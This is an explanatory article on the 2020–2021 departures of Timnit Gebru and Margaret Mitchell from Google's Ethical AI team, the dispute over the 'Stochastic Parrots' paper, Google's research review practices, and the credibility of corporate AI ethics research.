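# The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google and the credibility of corporate AI ethics

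## Google's Ethical AI team and the rules it worked under

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell are computer scientists who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, a group of about twelve people who studied the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Gebru left in December 2020, after Google ordered her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. Researchers and critics still cite the episode when they ask whether a company can employ people to study the harms of its own products and let them publish what they find, and whether companies' stated ethical principles constrain what they do.

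### Gebru, Mitchell and their team

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer, worked on audio circuits at Apple and then earned a Stanford doctorate in computer vision, the study of software that interprets images. In February 2018, while a researcher at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published Gender Shades, a test of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services, including IBM's and Microsoft's, were nearly perfect on white men. They misidentified the gender of dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The likely cause was the training data, since photographs scraped from the web include too many men and too many white and Western faces.

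Gebru had given her managers at Microsoft little warning that the study covered one of the company's products. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that a product manager questioned her about it and the matter ended there; the lab even put a newspaper article about the findings on its homepage. Microsoft was known for keeping its research division at some distance from the business.

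Gebru's main project at Microsoft, Datasheets for Datasets, adapted a practice from electronics. Engineers at Apple worked from standardized sheets that listed the properties of every component, and Gebru and her collaborators proposed that AI engineers document the contents of their training data in the same way. In January 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and seven others introduced model cards, which extend the idea to the finished model. A card records the conditions under which a model tends to be accurate and those under which it tends to fail.

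Mitchell specialized in software that describes pictures in words. At Microsoft she noticed that a system she was training captioned pale-skinned people as "person" and dark-skinned people as "Black person". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full-time, and in late 2017 she formed a small team for ethical AI research. Gebru hesitated to join it. Several women who had worked in Google Brain, the AI lab that housed the team, told her that the company was hostile to women and people of color. She accepted only when Mitchell offered to share the leadership, and started in September 2018.

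Gebru and Mitchell persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists alongside the usual computer scientists, which broadened the team's research. Most early work on AI fairness had looked for mathematical definitions that programmers could write into code. Members of the Ethical AI team also asked whether some AI technology should be off-limits, and criticized the industry's preference for building at massive scale. Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Google Brain researcher whom they came to see as an ally. Above Bengio were Megan Kacholia, who was Gebru's manager's manager by late 2020, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division.

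Google had several other groups working on what it called "responsible AI", including some in its research and global affairs divisions. Those groups kept closer to the company's business priorities, while the Ethical AI team was more independent and covered a wider range of topics. The team was also a small part of Google's responsible AI work. Dean said in December 2020 that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters, and a team of twelve is unlikely to have written most of them.

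### What the team changed, and what stood in its way

The team mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted it to shape products. Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails, made assumptions about gender, such as defaulting to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A member of the team had a quiet talk with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations the developers changed the feature so that it no longer used gendered pronouns. Model cards were a more visible success. Mitchell's team chose the name because it sounded neutral and offered the method around the company. The cloud computing division adopted it to show the public how well Google's face-detection software, for example, performs on different kinds of images.

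Google gave up potential revenue by limiting its face-recognition service. Microsoft and Amazon had for years sold services that customers, including the police, could use for almost anything. Google, with the team's help, launched one that recognized only public figures, and offered it only to media companies it had vetted. In a late 2018 update on its AI Principles, Google attributed its decision to hold back a general-purpose service to formal product review and did not mention the team. The team may still have influenced that decision, because the company's reviewers consulted in-house experts on fairness, but it is hard to say how much.

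The team did not have the power to stop a product in any of these cases. It depended on colleagues, who often did not listen or listened without acting. "It was like people really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened," Mitchell told Simonite of her early years at Google. Product teams that wanted safeguards could not count on engineers to build them, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. She and Gebru also said that colleagues left them out of meetings and email threads and denied them credit when their work had an effect. In 2019 they and two others circulated an internal document on the treatment of women in Google's research teams, alleging that senior managers dismissed observations about inequality as "temper tantrums". One Google researcher said that Gebru's readiness to confront people led some colleagues to avoid her, or certain technical topics, for fear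 of an argument about race and gender.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's written commitments on AI grew out of a staff protest. In September 2017 the company won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program to help analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones. Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, but The Intercept (2018) and Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that by early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest. The signers asked Google to pull out of Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018).

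That month Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until it had them. According to Fortune (2018), citing Defense One, she regretted that Google had taken the contract without such rules. Nearly a dozen employees resigned. Academics organized their own letters, and Gebru signed one while she was interviewing for her job. On June 1 Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Executives had played it down as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

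Google published the AI Principles the same month, calling them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They set seven objectives for AI: be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy design principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be made available for uses that fit the other six. Under scientific excellence, Google declared "a commitment to open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration" and promised to share knowledge by publishing research. This passage is the part of the document most relevant to the later dispute over a paper.

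Google also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google would still proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
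- technologies that collect or exploit information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with widely accepted principles of international law.

The weapons pledge was much narrower than the protesters' demand that Google build no warfare technology of any kind. In the same text, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more such work. The pledge's scope also depended on the words "principal purpose". Software that sorts drone footage for an analyst may help aim a strike without having injury as its principal purpose, and Google left such cases to its own judgment. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* adds that the list of excluded areas "may evolve", and in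 February 2025 the company removed the weapons pledge, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

### Who applied the Principles

By the end of 2018 Google had set up three levels of project review, none of which was the Ethical AI team. A "responsible innovation team", whose members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, first assessed each project and ran the review process from day to day. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on technology and applications. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including decisions that affected several products. This council is probably what Simonite calls the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel that Google added after the Maven protests and whose members included the engineering executive Marian Croak.

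Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, describes a procedure that resembles case law. Reviewers identify the principles at stake, weigh benefits against harms, apply precedents, and reach a decision that can itself become a precedent. Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Research papers could be reviewed as well as products. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes the review of a paper on a program that could learn to imitate a voice from a small amount of speech. Reviewers considered whether publication might help impostors, concluded that the potential for misuse was limited, and cleared the paper, although Google decided not to release code for building such models from arbitrary recordings. This review concerned the harm that a technology described in a paper could do. A paper arguing that Google's existing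 technology did harm would raise a different problem, and the company's published examples include no such paper.

Google also sought advice from outside the company. On March 26, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, to consider issues such as face recognition and fairness, and Google planned to publish a report on its discussions. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment". TechRadar's *Google forms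 advisory council to keep AI on the straight and narrow* (2019) notes that critics had objected to some of the appointments. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, and its reviewers could still consult external advisers when they thought it necessary.

### Publication approval

VentureBeat (2020) reported that Google researchers also had to get internal publication approval, through a system called PubApprove, before submitting any paper to a conference or journal. In an email to staff that Platformer published, Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for the review, and that reviewers often asked for changes and sometimes judged a paper unsuitable for submission.

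The reviewers' criteria are less clear. Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin that the standard review covered pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets. Dean, however, wrote of a "bar for publication" and faulted Gebru's paper for the research it left out, the kind of criticism conference referees make. An author who expected a confidentiality check could therefore be surprised to have a paper blocked over its scholarship.

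Google also seems to have enforced the two-week rule loosely. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employee activists, gathered data on internal reviews and found that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it, according to Vice. The group was campaigning on Gebru's behalf and had reason to choose a figure that helped her case, but if the figure is even roughly right, Google routinely approved papers late.

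Google treated fairness research with extra caution from the start. Its first paper on the subject, in 2016, was delayed for months while managers debated whether the company should publicly discuss discrimination by computer code at all. Mitchell's first publication there was about software that detects smiles. She chose the subject partly because it was so benign, but she still sat through rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to handle race and gender. In 2020 Google added a separate sensitive topics review for listed subjects. Researchers at the company told Simonite that AI papers often raised such concerns before release, and that authors could usually work through them with their managers.

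### Large language models and Google Search

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts a missing word or the next word in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct word more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can use as much of it as they can collect. The model learns the statistical patterns of the language, and by 2020 such models were better than earlier software at answering questions and telling favorable film reviews from hostile ones.

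Language models were growing fast. BERT, which Google created in 2018, learned from 3.3 billion words. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in June 2020, learned from almost half a trillion, had 175 billion parameters, and could write passable sonnets, jokes and computer code. Engineers took the text from the web, the easiest place to get so much, and there was far too much for anyone to clean or even to know what it contained. The models picked up racist and sexist language from it. Gebru had warned in Datasheets for Datasets about undocumented data, and the text used to train these models was an extreme case.

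Google was already using the technology in its core business. In October 2019 Dean and two vice presidents told reporters that BERT was helping Search understand long queries. When one reporter asked whether BERT might learn sexist patterns, Dean answered that Google looked at this in all its machine-learning launches, and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. Another asked whether the advertising team used BERT, and a search executive replied, "I'm sure they must be applying it." Vice reported that Search brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter of 2020. BERT was only one component of Search, so that figure does not measure what BERT itself earned.

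In September 2020, forty Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of the other responsible AI teams attended, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics. Nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, which was studying the models' risks on its own. The same month, Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asking whether she had published anything on the ethics of these systems. Bender had not, and the two agreed to write something together.

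## How Gebru and Mitchell came to leave Google

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020, Gebru and Bender began work on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which they presented at a conference on fairness and technology in March 2021. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues ran no experiments. They surveyed earlier studies and drew from them four risks of building ever larger language models.

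Training large language models takes a great deal of energy and money. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and others that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times what an average person is responsible for in a year. Training a basic version of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. The paper's main objection is that the harm and the benefits go to different people. People in the Maldives and Sudan suffer early from climate change, while developers build the largest models for English and not for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

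Besides being too large for anyone to document, the training data overrepresents some people. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The text used to train Switch-C, a Google model, excludes pages containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. That removes pornography, but probably also pages that gay and transgender people write for one another. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

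Their third concern is misdirected research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from leading language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They argue that a model can pass tests of language understanding by exploiting patterns in the words without grasping what the words mean, and many researchers were working to raise scores on these tests.

The paper's title refers to the last risk, that generated text will mislead readers. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Readers nevertheless assume that someone meant what the fluent text says. Extremists could use such text to fill recruitment forums, and fluent translations can hide serious errors. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as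 "attack them". Many researchers now dispute this description of language models, but Dean's public objections concerned energy use and bias.

The published version lists four authors: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. According to the acknowledgements, seven people wrote the paper, and some removed their names because their employer required it. In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) names the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Dean's statement that Gebru wrote the paper with four other Google employees and some outsiders matches this count. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* mentions six coauthors, four of them at Google, which also matches if the six exclude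 Gebru.

The published text differs somewhat from the one Google's reviewers saw. The draft Bender gave to MIT Technology Review in December 2020 had 128 references. The published version has 158 and covers Switch-C, which appeared in 2021. The four risks were already in the draft.

### From approval to the order to withdraw

Gebru was open about the project. Simonite reports that in October Dean wrote in a glowing annual review that she should help other teams make language software "consistent with our AI Principles". She told him about the paper in her reply, and he answered that the subject was outside his expertise but he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, who asked for a copy. The authors sent the draft to more than thirty researchers for comment. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she wanted reactions from people who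 built or used large language models, people who studied their biases, and people likely to disagree with the paper.

According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for publication approval on October 7, 2020, and Google approved it the next day. VentureBeat, drawing on the same letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, says a subject expert and Bengio approved it in September. The October date is more likely because it matches Dean's complaint that the authors gave one day's notice.

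Six weeks later, on Thursday, November 19, Gebru received a calendar invitation to a meeting that afternoon, with no stated subject. At the meeting, Kacholia told her that she had to retract the paper by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. As Gebru recalls, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about their reasons.

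Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. The criticism was unsigned, and Gebru was not to know who had contributed to it. By her recollection and the notes she took, it proposed no specific edits. The critics complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and they claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of large language models to avoid the problems the paper raised.

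Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She asked how she might revise the paper, and sent the reply to Kacholia on November 27, hoping there was room for "further conversation rather than just further orders". Kacholia answered on Monday, November 30. She did not address the reply's contents, but asked Gebru to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

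### Two emails and an exit

On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. The one to Kacholia set out her conditions, and accounts of it differ. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that nobody had published this email, so its contents are known only from other people's descriptions. In Simonite's version she asked for two things:

- an account of who had reviewed the paper, and how;
- a more transparent review process for future research.

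Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google agreed, and said that she would otherwise leave once she had time to make sure her team was not too destabilized. Dean described her email as a demand for the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, along with their exact feedback. He wrote that Gebru would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". He left out the second condition and her offer to remove her name. In both versions, she proposed to leave at a future date that she did not name, which was the point that later mattered most.

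The other email went to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, and Platformer published it in full. Gebru told the list about the order to retract the paper and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". She also urged her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because managers faced no consequences for ignoring them. She wrote that Bengio had filled 39% of his openings with women, compared with about 14% across the organization, and had no incentive to do so. She suggested that colleagues work on making leaders accountable and on pressure from outside the company, such as from Congress. Dean later told staff that she had asked them to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which is a harsh reading of the email but has some basis in it.

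Gebru was in Austin, Texas, on a road trip when one of her staff messaged her on the evening of December 2: "You resigned??" She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's company account. In a tweet that Gadgets 360 reproduced, Gebru wrote that Dean had fired her for the email to the list.

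Dean wrote to Google's researchers the next day. He said the paper had not met Google's bar for publication because it ignored later work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google accepted Gebru's decision to resign. He then posted a version online with somewhat different wording. In it, he wrote that "important gaps" had kept Google from being comfortable with its affiliation on the paper (The Jakarta Post, 2020).

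### One day's notice

Dean also complained that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline rather than two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Google Walkout for Real Change did not deny that the notice was short, but used its figures on late approvals to argue that such haste was normal.

Those figures record when reviewers approved papers, not when authors handed them in for review. A paper approved at the last minute may have waited two weeks for its review, so the figures do not directly refute Dean. However, Gebru's paper had been approved when she submitted it. By the activists' account, her own manager was one of the people who approved it, so she would not be solely responsible if the approval was a mistake.

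The two-week rule also does little to explain the timing of the order. Two weeks from October 7 ended on October 21, but Kacholia did not tell Gebru to withdraw the paper until November 19. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, found the substance of the review unusual as well. According to MIT Technology Review, he wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

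### Resigned or fired

Both sides agree that Gebru said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and that Google refused them and ended her employment the next day. Google calls this accepting a resignation. In a tweet quoted by Information Age, Gebru answered that she had not resigned and had said she would respond after her vacation. According to Vice, Bengio did not know of any resignation.

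Vice also reported that, under California law, a worker who gives a resignation date is considered fired if the employer ends the job immediately. By that rule, Google fired Gebru. Her case is arguably stronger, since she had not yet settled on a date and her leaving still depended on Google's answer. Kacholia's email supports the same conclusion. She wrote that the job should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, which acknowledged that Google was choosing the date. She also cited Gebru's conduct, which a company doesn't need to do when it is only accepting a resignation. Google can fairly reply that Gebru raised the prospect of leaving herself and that it had no duty to meet her terms, which may explain her departure but not its timing.

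Whether Gebru resigned or was fired has limited legal consequences. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so a firing is unlawful only if it breaks a specific rule, such as the bans on discrimination and retaliation. The distinction matters more for unemployment benefits, which people who quit without good cause usually cannot claim. In June 2021, Simonite reported that Google still maintained that Gebru had resigned, and mentioned no lawsuit by Gebru or Mitchell over their exits. In her May 2026 blog post *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender still writes that Google fired her co-authors.

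### Mitchell's suspension and dismissal

Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen the argument that Google could police itself. After Gebru's exit, she was confident that sexism and racism had played a part. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her company Gmail account for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. "I chose to go to Google knowing that I would face discrimination," she said in an interview quoted in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

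On January 20, 2021, Google said that it had suspended Mitchell and that she had set off an internal security system. Fortune (2021) reported that Google dismissed her on February 19 and that she announced it on Twitter. Google said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents", which means moving files out of its systems without permission. Mitchell's lawyers replied in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

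Both statements could be true. An employee who copies notes from a work account to document discrimination may well break a security rule, and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against someone who has been complaining. To judge the dismissal, an outsider would have to know which files Mitchell's script copied, including any beyond her own notes, and how Google had treated other employees who moved files in a similar way.

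### Rival explanations

The decision to block the paper was separate from the decision to end Gebru's employment, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

Gebru and many of her supporters believe that Google suppressed research critical of a profitable technology. A Google employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Kacholia's reference to product leaders in the November meeting also supports this view, if Gebru remembers it correctly. On the other hand, the paper was mild. Mitchell had expected readers to find it boring, an academic who saw it after submission called it "middle of the road", and it covered OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as Google's BERT. Commercial interest is a plausible reason for blocking the paper but a weaker one for expelling Gebru, because her expulsion brought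 the paper far more readers than a conference would have.

Gebru also blames racism and sexism. She told MIT Technology Review that she was Google's first Black woman research scientist, and that when she was about to become a manager, people asked whether she knew she could be fired. Others who became managers at her level told her nobody had asked them this. In late 2018 she and Mitchell complained to Dean about their rank and performance reviews. Google then promoted Gebru, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors.

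In another dispute, Gebru and a colleague warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After the man left Google, his lawyers accused the two women of defaming him, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. Gebru wrote in her email to the mailing list that the lawyers they hired had threatened to sue Google. Some managers may therefore have seen her as an adversary well before the paper, although this is not direct evidence of anyone's motives in November 2020. Her supporters also noticed the company's record with other critics. Fortune (2020) reported that on the day Gebru left, the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally firing workers who had helped organize protests.

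Google has pointed to Gebru's conduct. It told Simonite that managers were not more open about their criticism of the paper partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. One Google researcher, who called her behavior "very far outside the norm", described an argument in the summer of 2020. After a colleague posted enthusiastically about a new text-generation system, Gebru replied that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others carried on without mentioning her comment, she rebuked them for ignoring her. Gebru agrees that the exchange became heated but says it ended productively. Her conduct could explain why she left so quickly, since Google acted a day after her email to the mailing list. But Kacholia had ordered the paper withdrawn twelve days before that email, so the email cannot have prompted the order.

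Some people, whom Simonite does not name, suspected that other responsible AI groups with closer ties to product teams felt Gebru and her coauthors were intruding on their work. The Ethical AI team was not invited to the September meeting on language models, which is consistent with this suspicion but does not confirm it.

It is also unclear who made the decisions. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision about the paper, but he did not identify the "cross functional team" that reviewed the paper or say who had asked for the review. Less is known about the decision to end Gebru's employment. Her former team accused Kacholia of going around Bengio to fire her, according to WCLK (2020). Gebru first named Dean, but two weeks later told MIT Technology Review that she could not imagine him initiating it and that she suspected certain vice presidents, whom she did not name.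 Google investigated the departure but, as The Verge Today noted, did not reveal the results. Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in February 2027.

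## Whether a company's own ethics research can be trusted

Google said it ordered the "Stochastic Parrots" paper withdrawn because of its scholarly quality, and Gebru's supporters called the order suppression. Which account is right affects how far anyone should rely on Google's other research, since blocking weak papers makes a company's published work more reliable and blocking unwelcome ones makes it less so. Dean's objection about energy use is specific enough to check.

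### Dean's objection to the energy figure

At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean said that Google wanted research on the environmental effects of AI. But according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, he objected to using figures that were wrong by "close to a factor of a hundred" when better ones were available. He almost certainly meant the 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the paper had taken from Emma Strubell's 2019 study.

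*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) corrected that figure two months after Dean's remark. Its nine authors included Dean and the three Google researchers who had developed the procedure in question, an automated search for the best network design. Google's researchers had run the search on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winning designs. Strubell's group assumed that every trial used the full-size task, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average data center. Google's chips and data centers were also more efficient than average, which accounts for a further factor of about 4.7. The original estimate was therefore 88 times the corrected figure of 3.2 tonnes.

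Dean was therefore right about the size of the error. The corrected figure equals about eight months of an average person's emissions, rather than 57 years. Patterson and colleagues also partly support his complaint that the paper neglected work on efficiency. They estimate that training Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion parameters, emitted 59 tonnes, about a ninth as much as training the much smaller GPT-3. The Switch Transformer uses only a small part of its network on each word, so a model's size is a poor guide to its emissions.

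The paper's general point about energy still holds after the correction. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure Dean objected to. They also write that the use of a stand-in task "may not be obvious" to outsiders, and they thank Strubell for suggestions. Gebru and her coauthors could hardly have found the right number in the published literature in autumn 2020, although those at Google could have asked colleagues for it.

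Gebru's defense of the figure was weak. She told Reuters that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same estimate, which shows only that the mistake was common. Her supporters have better replies. Energy and cost take up one of the paper's eight sections, and Dean's other objection, that it ignored recent work on reducing bias, mainly concerns one more. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias but argued that they were not enough. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references. The conference accepted the paper, but its referees evidently let the 284-tonne figure stand, so acceptance does not prove that Google's reviewers had nothing useful to add.

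The reviewers' use of their knowledge is harder to defend. Dean wrote that Google aimed to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in the rigor of its review. A journal that finds a wrong figure normally sends the authors comments and asks for a revision. Google could have supplied the right number in November 2020, and the authors could have corrected the passage in a few minutes. Instead, by Gebru's account, Google ordered her to withdraw the paper before giving her any detailed criticism. The error was real, but an error of this kind does not explain the order. Five months later, Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, wrote that the paper raised "several legitimate issues".

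### The sensitive topics review

Google was also scrutinizing other papers in the same months. Its sensitive topics review began in June 2020, according to three employees who spoke to Dave and Dastin. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of listed subjects. These included politically delicate subjects, such as China, Israel and religion, and subjects close to Google's business, such as location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

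Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this review, but they documented three papers for which Google's reviewers asked for a milder description of the company's technology.

The first paper was about recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on services like YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". The authors removed all references to Google products. Their draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization, but the published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also does not credit Google researchers, for reasons Dave and Dastin could not determine.

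Researchers writing a paper on software for understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to, according to one source. The change was small, and the published paper still says they used Google Translate and had to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

The best-documented case is "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", whose authors found that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. On February 8, 2021, one of the authors, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. According to Reuters, he listed these changes:

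- "concerns" became "considerations", and "dangers" became "risks";
- the words "breach" and "sensitive" came out;
- references to Google technology came out;
- the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content came out.

Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said they had edited the text thoroughly because the paper used some legal terms inaccurately. That is a reasonable explanation for the edit to "breach", since whether a leak breaks the law is a legal question. But "concerns" is not a legal term, and removing a finding goes well beyond correcting terminology.

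All three papers were published, so these cases are evidence that Google softened research, not that it suppressed it. They also show Google's lawyers and managers doing work that no scientific referee would do. Mitchell, still at Google when Dave and Dastin interviewed her, said that blocking research for reasons inconsistent with good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

At the February 2021 meeting, Google promised to reform its review. Dean said the review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, which Google would introduce by the end of June, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. These changes would make the review quicker and easier to follow, but none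 that Reuters reported would have let readers outside Google see what reviewers had changed or blocked.

### The argument from selective publication

Critics of in-house ethics research need not show that any particular paper is false. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The employer can block a paper.
2. It has reason to block papers that would damage its business or reputation.
3. People outside the company cannot see what it has blocked.
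4. The published record is therefore likely to be more favorable to the company than the research behind it, and readers should discount it.

Suppose that a company's employees complete 100 studies of its products and that 50 of them find harm. Managers block 20 of those 50 and release everything else. The public sees 80 studies, of which 30 find harm. The published studies are all accurate, but 37.5% of them find harm, compared with 50% of all the studies completed. A reader cannot tell this record from one in which employees did only 80 studies and the company released them all. If the company disclosed that it had blocked 20 studies, without describing them, the reader could work out that between 30% and 50% of all the studies found harm.

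The discount should not apply equally to everything a company publishes. When its employees report harm from its own product, the finding is at least as believable as the same finding from a university, because the company had a reason to hold it back. Readers should be more doubtful about the overall balance of the record, and especially about a company's silence on a subject. The example also leaves out the effect of softened papers, which still count among the 80 but read as less worrying than they should. Nor does it include research that was never done. Researchers may avoid a subject because they expect trouble, which leaves the company with nothing to block. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was worried about this "chilling effect."

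Google can block its researchers' papers, and Dean acknowledged that he and Kacholia made the decision on Gebru's. It also plausibly has a motive to hide unfavorable findings, but the strength of that motive varies. Google gains little by hiding a technical fault it can fix, and a good deal by hiding a harm it cannot separate from a profitable product. Outsiders normally cannot see what a company blocks, but they sometimes find out because employees talk to reporters.

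Google's defenders can point to the 200 or more papers on responsible AI that its researchers published in the year before Gebru's departure. That number rules out a general ban on the subject. But it does not show whether Google held back other papers, because it counts only what Google released, as would the 80 studies that the managers in the invented example could cite.

A better defense is that employees can see things nobody else can. The corrected energy figure is an example, since only people at Google could measure the power its chips had used. Engineers can also see a model go wrong during training, which outsiders learn about only if the company reports it. However, the energy correction reflected well on Google, and a company can publish a flattering finding more easily than an argument that it should not build such large models at all.

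### Studies of ethics staff and of what companies publish

Most research on ethics teams examines whether they can change products, and only indirectly whether they can publish freely. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners at major companies about the structures that helped or hindered them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) brings together later studies of the same kind, in which staff describe decision-making as weak and unaccountable and say that product teams have different incentives from their own.

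*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Coworkers were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but managers prioritized product launches, the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics companies use to reward people, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the staff relied on. Without formal authority, they took personal risks when they raised problems, and those from marginalized backgrounds suffered most from this. The interviewees' accounts resemble what Mitchell and Gebru said about Google.

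Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Those who talked may have had more complaints than the rest, or the worst cases may have gone unreported. One of the four authors worked at Google Research, so two years after Mitchell's dismissal Google still let an employee co-author a critical study of corporate ethics work.

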